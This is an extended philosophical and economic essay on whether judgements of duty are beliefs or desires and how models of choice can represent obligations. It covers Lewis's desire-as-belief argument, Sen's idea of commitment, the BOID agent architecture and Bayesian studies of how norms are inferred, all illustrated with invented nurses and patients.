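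Cognitivists hold that Colm's judgement is a belief with moral content, which can be true or false. They can easily say that he believes he has a duty and doesn't care. But they must explain why people like him are rare, since someone who comes to believe they have a duty usually becomes more likely to act on it. Philippa Foot (for a time) and Peter Railton kept the Humean theory and attributed this connection between judgement and motivation to other causes, such as a moral upbringing that leaves most people wanting to do what they should. Anti-Humean cognitivists, such as John McDowell, hold that the belief should have been enough to motivate Colm, so either he is irrational or something, perhaps exhaustion, is blocking the belief's normal effect.

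Expressivists hold that "I must tell her" expresses a desire-like attitude, such as approval of telling her. Colm is a problem for them because he seems to make the judgement without having the attitude. They could say that he is only reporting what the rule requires, as an atheist might say that Catholics must go to Mass. They could also use Lewis's distinction between warm and cold desires and say that Colm has a cold one, too weak to keep him at work. We could test this by making the duty easier. Suppose the patient stops him on his way past and he could answer her in one sentence. If he tells her, he did have some desire to, and his wish to get home outweighed it. If he still walks on, with nothing to gain by it, he probably lacks even a cold desire to tell her.

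Colm is hardest to explain if a judgement of duty is a besire (a single state that is both a belief and a desire), because he seems to have only the belief half. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, reports a suggestion by Andrew McGonigal about "good" that also applies to "must" and might help here. Perhaps nobody has the full concept unless it motivates them, and a person like Colm uses the same word for a poorer concept. It's hard to see what evidence could favour this over the simpler description that Colm has the belief and lacks the desire.

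Any of these views can be weakened to apply only to rational people. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) lists several ways to do this, such as saying that a rational person who believes an act is right will want to do it. Colm doesn't refute that claim, because he may not be rational. Humeans can accept it too. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2016) points out that the Humean Michael Smith allows that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, which wouldn't make those desires beliefs. Lewis's formal argument threatens even this weaker claim, because it seems to show that a perfectly rational person's desires can't match their beliefs about what is good.

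### Lewis's argument

Let *A* be any claim about the world, such as "the patient hears her odds". Let *A°* (pronounced "A halo") be the claim that *A* is good. As Hájek and Pettit note, we could also read it as the claim that *A* is right, so the argument bears on duty as well. *C* is a person's credence, another word for subjective probability, and *V(A)* is how strongly they desire *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis holds that for every *A*, a rational person has

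$$V(A)=C(A^\circ)$$

Someone who is 70% sure that it would be good for the patient to hear her odds should desire it to degree 0.7.

Lewis adds the assumption of Invariance, that learning that *A* is true doesn't change how much a person values *A*. With a subscript for what the person has learned,

$$V_A(A)=V(A)$$

The thesis is supposed to hold after the person learns something as well as before. If they learn *A*, their credence in *A°* becomes *C(A°|A)*, the probability of *A°* given *A*, so their desire for *A* must become *C(A°|A)* too. By Invariance, that desire is the same as it was before. Therefore

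$$C(A^\circ\mid A)=C(A^\circ)$$

In other words, *A* and *A°* must be independent, so finding out whether the patient has heard her odds can't change anyone's opinion about whether her hearing them is good.

Suppose Nadia, a doctor on leave, thinks there is an even chance that the patient has heard her odds and an even chance that hearing them is good, and treats the two questions as unrelated. She then gives each of the four combinations of answers a probability of 1/4. A colleague who knows both answers tells her only that at least one is yes, so she learns "*A* or *A°*". She rules out the combination in which both are no and keeps the other three in the same proportions. This is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising credences.

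| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Has heard, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hasn't heard, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hasn't heard, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Two of the three remaining combinations include *A°*, so its probability has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But only one of the two combinations in which the patient has heard includes *A°*, so the probability of *A°* given *A* is still 1/2. *A* and *A°* are therefore no longer independent.

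By the desire-as-belief thesis, Nadia should now desire *A* to degree 2/3. If she then learned that the patient had heard, she should desire *A* to degree 1/2. Invariance rules out that change, so she can't satisfy all three of the thesis, Invariance and Bayesian updating. Campbell (2017) explains in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the thesis than Bayesian updating.

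He had a reason for assuming Invariance. He used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of *A* is an average over all the complete ways things could be if *A* is true:

$$V(A)=\sum_{w}C(w\mid A)\,u(w)$$

Here *w* is one complete way things could be and *u* is its value to the person. The probabilities in the formula are already conditional on *A*, so learning *A* doesn't change them. If the values *u* don't change either, *V(A)* can't change.

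### Giving up Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson object that in Jeffrey's theory the values do change. Jeffrey's *V* is usually understood as news value, or how much a person would welcome learning that something is true. A claim that can't be false, such as "either the patient recovers or she doesn't", is no news at all, and Jeffrey gives it a value of 0. The values of the two possibilities must therefore average out to 0:

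$$V(B)\,C(B)+V(\text{not }B)\,C(\text{not }B)=0$$

Suppose Nadia thinks a patient has an even chance of recovery, and recovery is worth 20 more to her than the alternative. Then news of recovery is worth 10 and news of the opposite is worth −10. If her credence in recovery rises to 0.9, the values become 2 and −18. Once she is certain of recovery, news of it is worth nothing, because she already knows. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance is also needed for another negative result, which Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi present in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

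A defender of Lewis could answer that only the zero point has moved. Recovery is still worth 20 more than the alternative, and Nadia cares about her patient as much as ever. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that her ranking of complete outcomes needn't change. Their objection is therefore strong if *V* measures how welcome some news would be, but much weaker if it measures goodness from a fixed zero. However, anyone who uses a fixed zero has to explain where it comes from, because preferences alone don't determine one.

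Bradley and List question Invariance on different grounds. They divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and consider a person who treats the two as independent. If Nadia is such a person, learning only facts doesn't change her opinions about what is good. The desire-as-belief thesis and Invariance can then both hold for her desires about matters of fact. The colleague's message caused trouble because it mixed a fact with an evaluation. Williams similarly thinks it isn't obvious that someone could receive only that piece of information.

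But people do learn things that bear on both. If Nadia trusts the ward staff, the news that they told the patient is some evidence that telling her was right. Bradley and List accept this, and reply that we should then expect Nadia to value the telling more highly once she learns it happened. So the contradiction arises only where there was no good reason to believe in Invariance.

### Does *A°* keep the same meaning?

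Lewis also assumed that *A°* is the same claim before and after Nadia hears from her colleague, but Hájek and Pettit suggest that it may not be. When Nadia calls something good, she may mean that *she* approves of it, in which case what she means depends on her state of mind at the time. After the colleague's message, the claim that used to be *A°* has a probability of 2/3, but a different claim may now have to match her desire.

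Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it made the thesis almost trivial, because for nearly any strength of desire, we can find *some* claim that the person believes to the same degree. We would have no reason to call that claim "*A* is good". Hájek and Pettit answer that several existing moral theories specify how the meaning should vary. On one common theory, the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. If Nadia's probabilities change, the meaning of "right for Nadia" changes too.

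They argue that this also works for duties that don't aim at the best results. Someone who believes that she must keep her own promises, whatever happens elsewhere, still has to rely on her memory of what she promised. If she has a duty not to harm anyone, she has to judge how likely each option is to cause harm. What is right for her then depends on what she believes.

The drawback is that people may no longer contradict each other. If Nadia says that telling the patient is good and Victor says it isn't, each is describing their own approval, and both can be correct. Hájek and Pettit think Nadia and Victor could still have something to argue about if they assume that their minds work alike, since a difference would then suggest that one of them has made a mistake. That assumption seems reasonable when people differ over probabilities, but it's less convincing when they differ, as Victor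 and Fiona do, about how much peace of mind matters.

Campbell accepts Invariance for the sake of argument and finds a different fault. Let *H* be the claim that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good if a good state of affairs obtained, so by the desire-as-belief thesis *H* has a value of 1 and its negation has a value of 0. From this, Campbell derives

$$C(A^\circ)=C(H\mid A)$$

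If the thesis is true, a person's credence in *A°* is the conditional probability she assigns to a good state of affairs (*H*) given that the patient hears her odds (*A*). Suppose Nadia starts with *A* and *H* as independent claims, each with probability 1/2, and learns that at least one is true. The probability of *H* rises to 2/3, but her credence in *A°* stays at 1/2 because the probability of *H* given *A* doesn't change. Her credence in *A°* therefore still matches her desire for *A*. According to Campbell, Lewis could produce a mismatch only by treating *A°* as a separate claim from the start, which the thesis doesn't allow.

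Campbell also identifies Lewis's best reply. In earlier work on "if" sentences, Lewis had argued that no single claim can have a probability that equals a given conditional probability however a person's credences change. If he was right, nothing could play the role that Campbell gives *A°*, so the thesis would fail. Campbell responds that this would be a new argument, and that the earlier results are controversial. Campbell's criticism is therefore effective against the argument Lewis gave, but it doesn't establish that the thesis is true.

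### Causal decision theory

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, offer the anti-Humean three possible replies to Lewis's result. The anti-Humean can say that the result concerns only wildly idealised reasoners, deny that decision theory can express the anti-Humean view at all, or change the decision theory.

Jeffrey's theory evaluates an act partly by what it indicates. If Colm stays in bed all day, that may be a sign that he is ill, and the theory counts the illness against staying in bed. Causal decision theory counts only what staying in bed would cause, so it replaces the conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's formula with probabilities of what would happen if the person did the act. Learning that *A* is true can change those probabilities, so the step Lewis used to derive Invariance no longer works.

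Williams argues that the contradiction comes back for someone who knows exactly how results depend on acts. That person's causal probabilities are the same as the ordinary conditional ones, so Lewis's argument applies again. Williams finds the same problem for people who know the objective chances.

One version of causal decision theory does escape. It uses the probabilities of claims of the form "if I did this, that would happen". Williams rejects it because of what it recommends in a game with the devil. If you play, the devil flips a coin a huge number of times. You go to hell if every flip comes up heads, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse, you get one sweet. On some leading accounts of "if", the claim "if we flipped the coin, it wouldn't come up heads every time" is simply true, although there is a tiny chance that it would. The decision theory then gives hell no weight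 and recommends playing for the extra sweet. This is a serious objection to combining that decision theory with those accounts of "if", but another account might avoid it.

### Being sure and caring a lot

Bradley and Stefánsson have an objection to the simple desire-as-belief thesis that doesn't use Invariance. A 2015 draft of *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* sets it out in detail. You are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are 90% sure that it would be good if Ann were saved, so according to the thesis you desire that she be saved to degree 0.9. No desire can exceed degree 1, so saving both friends can be at most about 11% more desirable than saving Ann alone. But most people would think it roughly twice as desirable, meaning that they would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither.

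The thesis gives that answer only if you are at most 50% sure that saving Ann is good. With six friends in the water, you could be at most about 17% sure that saving any one of them is good. The thesis goes wrong because it uses a single number for both how sure a person is that something is good and how good they think it is. Changing to causal decision theory doesn't help.

The same problem arises with duty. Colm may be certain that he must return a colleague's pen and only fairly sure that he must tell the patient her odds, yet think the second duty, if it exists, is far more important. A model that recorded only his credence in each duty would rank returning the pen first.

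Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis that keeps the two numbers apart. A rational person desires something to the degree that they *expect* it to be good:

$$V(A)=\sum_{g}g\;C(G_g\mid A)$$

Here *G* with the subscript *g* is the claim that the world is good to degree *g*. If Nadia thinks telling the patient has a 60% chance of leading to a world worth 10 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth 5, her desire to tell the patient should have degree 8. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this, although Humeans will say that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is and anti-Humeans will deny it.

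The formula follows from Jeffrey's theory if every complete outcome has a degree of goodness. But Bradley and Stefánsson show that if those degrees are fixed, the formula reintroduces Invariance. They avoid this by letting the set of worlds that count as good to a given degree change with the person's values, much as Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" change.

Williams observes that Broome's version also doesn't explain how a belief such as "giving this money to charity is good" moves someone, because the only judgements of value it requires are about complete outcomes. Most judgements of duty, like that belief, are about particular acts. Colm can be sure of "I must tell her" without having any view about how good the world would be afterwards.

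### Where a model would put duty

So Lewis's argument doesn't prove that judgements of duty aren't beliefs. It counts against one exact equation between desire and belief, and only with assumptions that his critics have good reasons to reject. If it did succeed, it would also be a problem for expressivists who identify the belief that something is good with a desire for it, even though they too oppose the view Lewis was attacking. Williams notes that they seem to need much the same equation.

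The choice between the accounts does affect what someone building a model would write down, and Colm and Dora make the differences visible.

| What a judgement of duty is | Entry for Dora | Entry for Colm |
|---|---|---|
| A belief, which moves people who also want to do their duty | A credence that she has the duty, and a weight for how much she cares about doing her duty | A similar credence, with a weight of zero |
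| A belief that moves rational people by itself | A credence that she has the duty, and how important she thinks it is | The same kind of entry, with his inaction recorded as an error |
| A desire-like attitude | The strength of her attitude | A very weak attitude, or none if he is only reporting the rule |
| Belief and desire in one state | One entry that affects both her beliefs and her motivation | No entry, or one for a poorer concept |

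A Humean cognitivist needs separate entries for the belief about duty and the desire to act on it, because the two can vary independently. An anti-Humean cognitivist can treat a judgement of duty as a kind of belief, but Bradley and List's division still gives a reason to keep it apart from beliefs about survival rates, because evidence about survival needn't change it. An expressivist counts the judgement as a desire, but the modeller can still record it separately from what Dora would like to happen. If the judgement is a besire, it won't fit entirely under belief or desire, so the natural solution is to give it its own entry.

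We don't have to settle what a judgement of duty is to use the tests of evidence and release. If the professional body withdraws the rule against volunteering a prognosis, a cognitivist expects Dora to stop believing that she has the duty. An expressivist expects her to stop disapproving of telling patients, since she disapproved of it only as a breach of the rule. On the besire view, she loses a single state that was both the belief and the disapproval. All three accounts predict that she will now say yes, and that a trial about survival would not have changed her answer. The tests depend on what her judgement responds to, and the accounts can agree about that while disagreeing about what the judgement is.

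Colm's case shows why the tests should use what people say as well as what they do. Withdrawing the rule that staff must answer patients' questions wouldn't change his behaviour, because he was going home anyway. An observer who knew only his choices would conclude that he saw no duty. But if someone asked him before and after the withdrawal whether he had to tell the patient, his answer would change from yes to no.

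## How can a model of choice represent duty without calling it a want?

Economists usually give each person one ranking and assume that the person picks whatever is at the top. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave each person two rankings, one for subjective preferences, which the person ordinarily acts on, and one for ethical preferences, which the person has when they make themselves weigh everyone's interests equally. Colm's subjective ranking puts going home first. His ethical ranking presumably puts answering the patient first, so a model with both rankings represents the duty he ignored.

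Harsanyi's two rankings don't explain why Dora doesn't tell patients their odds. She would like to tell them, and weighing everyone's interests equally would probably lead her to do so too, but neither ranking contains the rule that stops her. As the essay *Amartya Sen's commitments* describes, the economist Amartya Sen also found that Harsanyi gave no basis for choosing between the two rankings when they conflict.

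### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) separated two ways of acting on a concern for others. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. A nurse who comforts a patient because she can't bear to see him frightened acts from sympathy. Economists can describe her choice easily, because comforting him makes her better off too. Dora acts from commitment, since she gains nothing by keeping quiet and would rather the patient knew. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", which much of economics had treated as identical.

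Dora may still sleep better for having kept the rule. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, argues that the reason for an act, rather than the welfare the person expects from it, determines whether it is an act of commitment. If Dora keeps quiet because the rule forbids her to speak, she acts from commitment even if she sleeps better as a result.

Sen also proposed that people rank their own rankings. Someone who prefers lamb to vegetarian food may wish he had the opposite taste, and may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. He thought moral judgements could take this form. We could then record one ranking of what Colm would enjoy, another that he thinks he should act on, and his view that the second is morally better. A person with a single ranking for all these purposes would be the "rational fool" of Sen's title. But the proposal has a gap like Harsanyi's, because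 we can know which ranking Colm considers better without knowing which one he will follow.

Sen went further in a later paper, *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), which holds that people can follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. One of his arguments concerns cooperation, which can be illustrated by two nurses on successive shifts who each decide whether to write full notes for the other. If both do, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, she gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each nurse gains 1 by skipping the notes, whatever her colleague does, so if both pursue their own goals they get 1 each. If both follow a rule to write the notes, they get 3 each. They act *as if* they ranked writing notes first, and Peacock reports Sen's point that such people satisfy their true preferences better than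 if they had acted on them directly. An economist who inferred the nurses' goals from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that they like writing notes.

### One ranking with several causes

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees that economists have neglected commitment but doesn't think they need several kinds of preference. He argues that they should use "preference" only in its wide sense, for one overall ranking, and study what produces that ranking. In Dora's case, the rule affected the ranking more than her opposing wish for patients to know.

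Pettit objects to the idea that Dora has left her own goals behind. In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (Pettit, 2005), he suggests that a committed person forms a new goal, perhaps only for the occasion. On this view, the nurse who writes full notes has made it her goal to do her part. According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Pettit thinks the ordinary theory can describe such people if it distinguishes "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires, much as Lewis distinguishes warm from cold ones. Schmid takes Sen's side. He argues that the goal may belong to a group, so that each nurse acts on the group's goal rather than her own.

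Hausman's ranking is enough to predict Dora's answer today. To predict her answer after the professional body withdraws the rule, we also need his list of causes, with the rule as a separate item. If we follow Pettit and say that Dora has the goal of keeping the rule, the model must record that this goal disappears when someone with authority releases her, to distinguish it from Victor's concern for peace of mind, which doesn't. So for someone like Dora, all three record much the same information, but they disagree about whether to call it a preference, a goal or neither.

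Colm is harder for Hausman. His judgement that he must tell the patient had no effect on his final ranking, so it isn't among the causes of that ranking and drops out of the model. Sen's version keeps it. (A further question, whether choices like Dora's count towards her own welfare, doesn't affect how we predict them.)

### Three ways to write down Dora's rule

A modeller can put the rule into the calculation as a cost. Dora's utilities gave 10 for telling and 6 for silence. Subtract a fixed amount *c* from any action that breaks the rule:

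$$U'(a)=U(a)-c\,b(a)$$

Here *b(a)* is 1 if action *a* breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. With *c* = 20, telling scores −10 and silence still scores 6.

Alternatively, we can treat the rule as a constraint. We remove every action that breaks it and let Dora choose the best of the actions that remain. No number represents the rule, and her utilities don't change.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List have developed a third approach, in which preferences depend on reasons. Each option has properties, such as "the patient knows her odds" or "breaks a rule". Some of these count as reasons for the person in the situation, and their preferences depend on how they weigh *combinations* of those reasons. A rule can therefore matter a lot in one combination and not at all in another. Dora might think the rule matters except when a life is at risk, because nobody could have meant it to cover such cases.

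All three approaches explain Dora's silence in the original case, so we have to raise the stakes to distinguish them. In the table, the advantage of telling is how much higher Dora's utility is for telling than for silence, leaving the rule aside.

| Why the patient's knowing matters | Advantage of telling | Cost of 20 | Constraint | Reason of weight 20, or 0 if a life is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
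| She would like to know | 4 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| It slightly raises her chance of accepting a life-saving treatment | 15 | Silent | Silent | Tells |
| She is about to sell her house on bad assumptions | 18 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| She is about to ruin her whole family on bad assumptions | 50 | Tells | Silent | Tells |
| She will almost certainly die if she doesn't know | 100 | Tells | Silent | Tells |

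If speaking carries a fixed penalty of 20, Dora speaks once the total advantage passes 20. Under an absolute constraint, she never speaks. Neither model fits if she speaks for an advantage of 15 and stays silent for 18, because her choice then depends on what the stakes consist of as well as their total. A constraint with an exception for danger to life would fit those two choices, but it would also keep her silent when the family is about to lose everything.

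The approaches also differ when it is uncertain what the rule forbids. Dora may be only half sure that it forbids hints, such as advising a patient to put her affairs in order. If the penalty for breaking the rule is 20, a hint has an expected penalty of 10, and she should give it whenever its advantage exceeds 10. Treating the rule as a constraint means also deciding how much risk of a breach to allow. Allowing none would leave Dora with very little to say to patients. If she allows up to 25%, she may make either of two remarks that each carry an independent 20% risk, but not both, because the risk that at least one breaks the rule is 36%.

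### Why almost anything can look like maximising

If Dora stays silent in all five cases, a constraint explains her choices, but so does a penalty of 101. If she also stays silent in a case with an advantage of 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 explains that too. No finite list of choices can rule out a large enough penalty.

Even an absolute constraint can look like the pursuit of a high score. Take Dora's utilities *u*, assume none is below zero, and score her options like this:

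$$\text{telling: }\frac{u}{1+u}\qquad\qquad \text{silence: }1+\frac{u}{1+u}$$

The fraction is always less than 1, so telling scores less than 1 however much it is worth to her. Silence scores at least 1 even if it is worth nothing, so someone who always picks the option with the higher score never breaks the rule.

Gambles in which the rule isn't at issue show that the score doesn't measure what Dora wants. Suppose she can choose either a certain outcome worth 3 or an even chance of outcomes worth 9 or 0, and must stay silent either way. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 4.5 to 3, but the average score ranks the certain outcome higher, 1.75 to 1.45. The score reproduces her choices between certain outcomes by misrepresenting how much she values everything else.

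A modeller who wants to fit the gambles as well can describe the outcomes more fully, as Savage did for Smith. In a version of a common example in economics, a nurse leaves the last biscuit on the plate because taking it would be rude, but takes a biscuit when there are two. She seems to prefer no biscuit to a biscuit, and also the reverse. The inconsistency disappears if "taking the last biscuit" and "taking one of two" are different outcomes. In the extreme case, we include the whole situation in the description of each option, and everyone becomes Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants to do exactly what he does. That description fits both Dora and Colm, but it doesn't predict what either will do next.

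A model that maximises something isn't necessarily a model of wants. That depends on which part of it changes when the facts change. If *c* is attached to breaking the rule, withdrawing the rule makes *b(a)* zero for telling and leaves Dora's utilities of 10 and 6 unchanged. If the modeller has instead lowered the utility of telling from 10 to −10, the model still predicts silence after the rule is withdrawn, which is the mistake made by the learner that observed Dora's choices between clips. The two versions give the same answer while the rule is in force.

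### A separate component for obligations

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) sets out the design Broersen later discussed, which has a separate component for obligations. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, the design's four components. Intentions here are plans the agent has already committed to. Each component holds rules of the form "if this, then that". Dora's obligations component would contain "don't volunteer a prognosis", and her desires component would contain "let the patient know".

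The agent starts with a list of its observations and adds conclusions one at a time. It first applies every belief rule it can. Then it applies one rule from whichever other component has priority, adds the result to the list, and returns to the belief rules. It can't apply a rule whose conclusion contradicts something already on the list, so earlier components overrule later ones. When no more rules apply, the list contains the agent's goals, and a planner works out how to achieve them.

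Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be put in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues call an agent realistic if its beliefs come first, as they do in six of these orders. An agent that put desires before beliefs could engage in wishful thinking, such as concluding that it was going on a long holiday when it had no time off. Among realistic agents, "stable" ones put existing intentions before both obligations and desires, "social" ones put obligations before desires, and "selfish" ones do the opposite.

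The main example in the paper is a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go, and is obliged not to spend too much if it does. It wants a good hotel, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight, so only a cheap hotel would keep the trip within budget. An agent of type BIOD (the letters give the order) proceeds as follows:

1. It believes that the ticket is expensive.
2. It adds its intention to go to the conference.
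3. Going to the conference triggers the obligation not to spend too much.
4. It returns to its beliefs and concludes that it must take a cheap hotel.
5. Its desire for a good hotel now contradicts the list, so the agent leaves it out.

A BIDO agent puts desire before obligation, so it adds the good hotel after the intention and overspends. The two agents have the same beliefs, intentions, obligations and desires, and differ only in how they order them.

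Dora stays silent under a social order and tells the patient under a selfish one. A BIOD agent that had already planned to tell the patient this afternoon would do so despite the rule, because its intention comes first, unless it reconsidered the plan. We can represent Colm with a selfish order. His wish to go home overrides his duty to answer the patient, but the duty stays in the obligations component, so we don't have to conclude that he saw no duty. If the professional body withdraws a rule, the modeller deletes it from the obligations component and leaves the desires alone.

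Some duties also arise only when another duty is broken, so the agent has to look ahead. In an example that Broersen and colleagues take from earlier work, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and he must warn Bob if he isn't going to do his task. The duty to warn Bob doesn't exist until Al drops the task, but it should affect whether he drops it, because failing to warn Bob may do more damage than failing to do a trivial task. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete lists of goals and then chooses among them.

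The orders don't depend on how much is at stake. A social agent puts every obligation before every desire, which makes its obligations work like constraints. To get a Dora who speaks when a life is at risk, we would have to add an obligation to save lives and rank it above the rule about prognoses. The 2001 design allows such rankings among obligations but doesn't represent the reasons for them. *BOID** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022), a revision of the design, illustrates this with an agent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The revision adds rules that work backwards from a purpose, such as "in order to save a life, you ought to help", so that the agent can compare the value of saving a life with the value of keeping a promise.

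Alternatively, a modeller can leave the order partly unspecified. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, mention agents with no general priority between desires and obligations. Such agents seem more like most people, but the model then has the same gap as Harsanyi's account, because the agents need some other way to settle a conflict.

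### Do people separate norms from desires?

BOID is a design for software, and its examples aren't evidence of how people understand one another. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether ordinary people distinguish social norms from desires when they explain others' behavior. They proposed that a desire belongs to one person, while a norm applies to everyone in the same place. We can therefore learn about a norm by watching several people, even if their desires differ.

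Imagine that you are in a foreign cafeteria and think there is an even chance of a norm that people return their trays. You expect 20% of people to leave their trays if the norm exists and 60% if it doesn't. Someone leaves a tray. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the norm falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.6}=0.25$$

Then a stranger asks that person to take it back. If you think a stranger would do this half the time when there is a norm and 5% of the time when there isn't, the probability rises to about 0.77. (These numbers are invented, but Tan and Ong's participants changed their minds in the same directions.)

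Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States online. Each read two stories, one about a diner who leaves a tray and one about a pedestrian who drops some paper. In both, a bystander sees this happen and can object or say nothing. Some participants judged how likely the norm and the desires were to begin with, and others judged how likely each action was given a norm, a desire or both. Tan and Ong used these answers to set the numbers in several models. Another group inferred the norm and the desires from what the characters did, and Tan and Ong calculated the correlation between their judgements and the models' conclusions, where 1 would be a perfect match.

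| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires are independent, and both affect actions | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the model in which norms affect desires and both affect actions. It had the highest average correlation over the two stories, but the correlations support it only weakly. In the tray story it did no better than the model with desires alone, and the best result came from the broadly Humean model, in which a norm can't influence the actions of anyone who doesn't want to comply. The case for including norms rests mainly on the littering story, where people are more likely to want one thing and think they should do another.

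The direct judgements are better evidence. When Tan and Ong told participants what a character wanted, the behaviour participants expected still depended on whether the norm existed. Participants also thought people were more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm of returning it. So people seem to think norms influence action separately from desires, but that norms and desires are related. Tan and Ong stress that this concerns how people understand behaviour, not whether a duty can really move someone without a desire.

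Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built the same assumption into simulated agents. The agents eat apples, which stop growing back if nobody cleans a river that gets dirty. Each agent has a reward function for its own desires and a separate set of beliefs about which norms everyone shares. It subtracts a cost from its reward for breaking a prohibition, in proportion to the probability it assigns to the norm. When an obligation comes into force, such as a cleaner's duty to clean a dirty river, the agent instead stops collecting rewards and plans how to fulfil the obligation, while still counting the cost of its actions and of breaking prohibitions.

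A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms, and it considered 68 possible norms. It expected the others to pursue their own interests, so when they passed up an apple, it had evidence of a norm. Within 300 steps it had learned most of the five. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, in which its average confidence was only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence against the duty.

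It found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it was confident about were real. Some of the false norms were near-duplicates, such as two versions of the same rule with different amounts of dirt. Others came from regularities that had nothing to do with duty. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55% dirty, so newcomers concluded that doing so was forbidden.

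A prohibition on eating too many apples also persisted as new agents replaced those that died, even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each applied to only one role, so newcomers had fewer examples to watch. Three agents that started with no norms still converged on some, many of which served no purpose.

Separating norms from rewards makes a difference in these simulations, but Oldenburg and Tan made the task easier than it would be with people. The newcomer updates only its beliefs about norms and doesn't have to learn what the others want. The programmers gave the agents a motive to comply, so the results concern how agents learn what a norm requires, not why anyone would obey it. Assuming that everyone shares the same norms would also mislead an observer about a duty that only one person perceives. If Dora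 had misread the rulebook and was the only nurse who kept quiet, the observer would take her colleagues' behaviour as evidence that no rule existed and would probably attribute her silence to what she wants.

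## What goes wrong when all three are recorded as what a person wants?

An observer who attributes Dora's silence to what she wants will predict it correctly while the rule is in force. The mistake does more harm when someone uses the record to decide what would be good for her. Clinics, employers and governments often have only a list of what people chose or said, and they try to help by giving people more of the same. This can go wrong when a choice was based on a false belief or made from duty, and better information helps only with false beliefs.

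### A request based on a false belief

Suppose Fiona falls ill herself. She asks the staff not to tell her the odds because she still fears that hearing them could shorten her life, and a clerk writes down "doesn't want to know". If hearing the odds is harmless, the staff do what she asked but leave her with an outcome worth 6 by her own utilities instead of 10. She probably never finds out, so she won't complain.

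Victor falls ill too and makes the same request, which the clerk records in the same words. He values peace of mind more than knowledge, so the staff serve him well by keeping quiet. If they told both patients about the survival trial, only Fiona would withdraw her request. But the clerk's notes give the staff no reason to tell either of them.

### A sacrifice recorded as a benefit

Dora works every Christmas Day because she thinks nurses without children owe it to those with children. She would much rather be at her sister's. One year her sister offers her £200 to come, and Dora turns it down. An economist who measures the value of something by what people give up for it would conclude that working on Christmas Day is worth at least £200 to her. A manager who believed this might also assign her to work on New Year's Day, thinking she would like it.

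The economist has counted a loss as a gain. Dora isn't wrong about any fact, so giving her more information wouldn't correct the error. The manager would have to ask her why she works that day, or find out what she would do if her colleagues told her she didn't owe it to them to work.

Hausman's wide sense of preference includes duties, but it need not lead to the same error. As Lehtinen explains in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (2013), Hausman agrees with Sen that satisfying a person's preferences isn't the same as making the person better off. So we can say that Dora prefers, in the wide sense, to work at Christmas, as long as we don't infer that it is good for her.

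### Manifest and true preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi dealt with false beliefs by distinguishing two kinds of preference. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that come from factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for choosing. Fiona's true preference is to know her odds, although her manifest preference is not to know them.

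Harsanyi was a utilitarian who thought society should try to satisfy people's true preferences. He also held a principle of preference autonomy, that a person's own wants and preferences are the final test of what is good for them. He saw no conflict between the two. If we say that Fiona wants something that is bad for her, we mean that it conflicts with what she wants at a deeper level. We can use the 10 and the 6 in her own column to work out that she would be better off knowing, without relying on anyone else's opinion about what patients should value.

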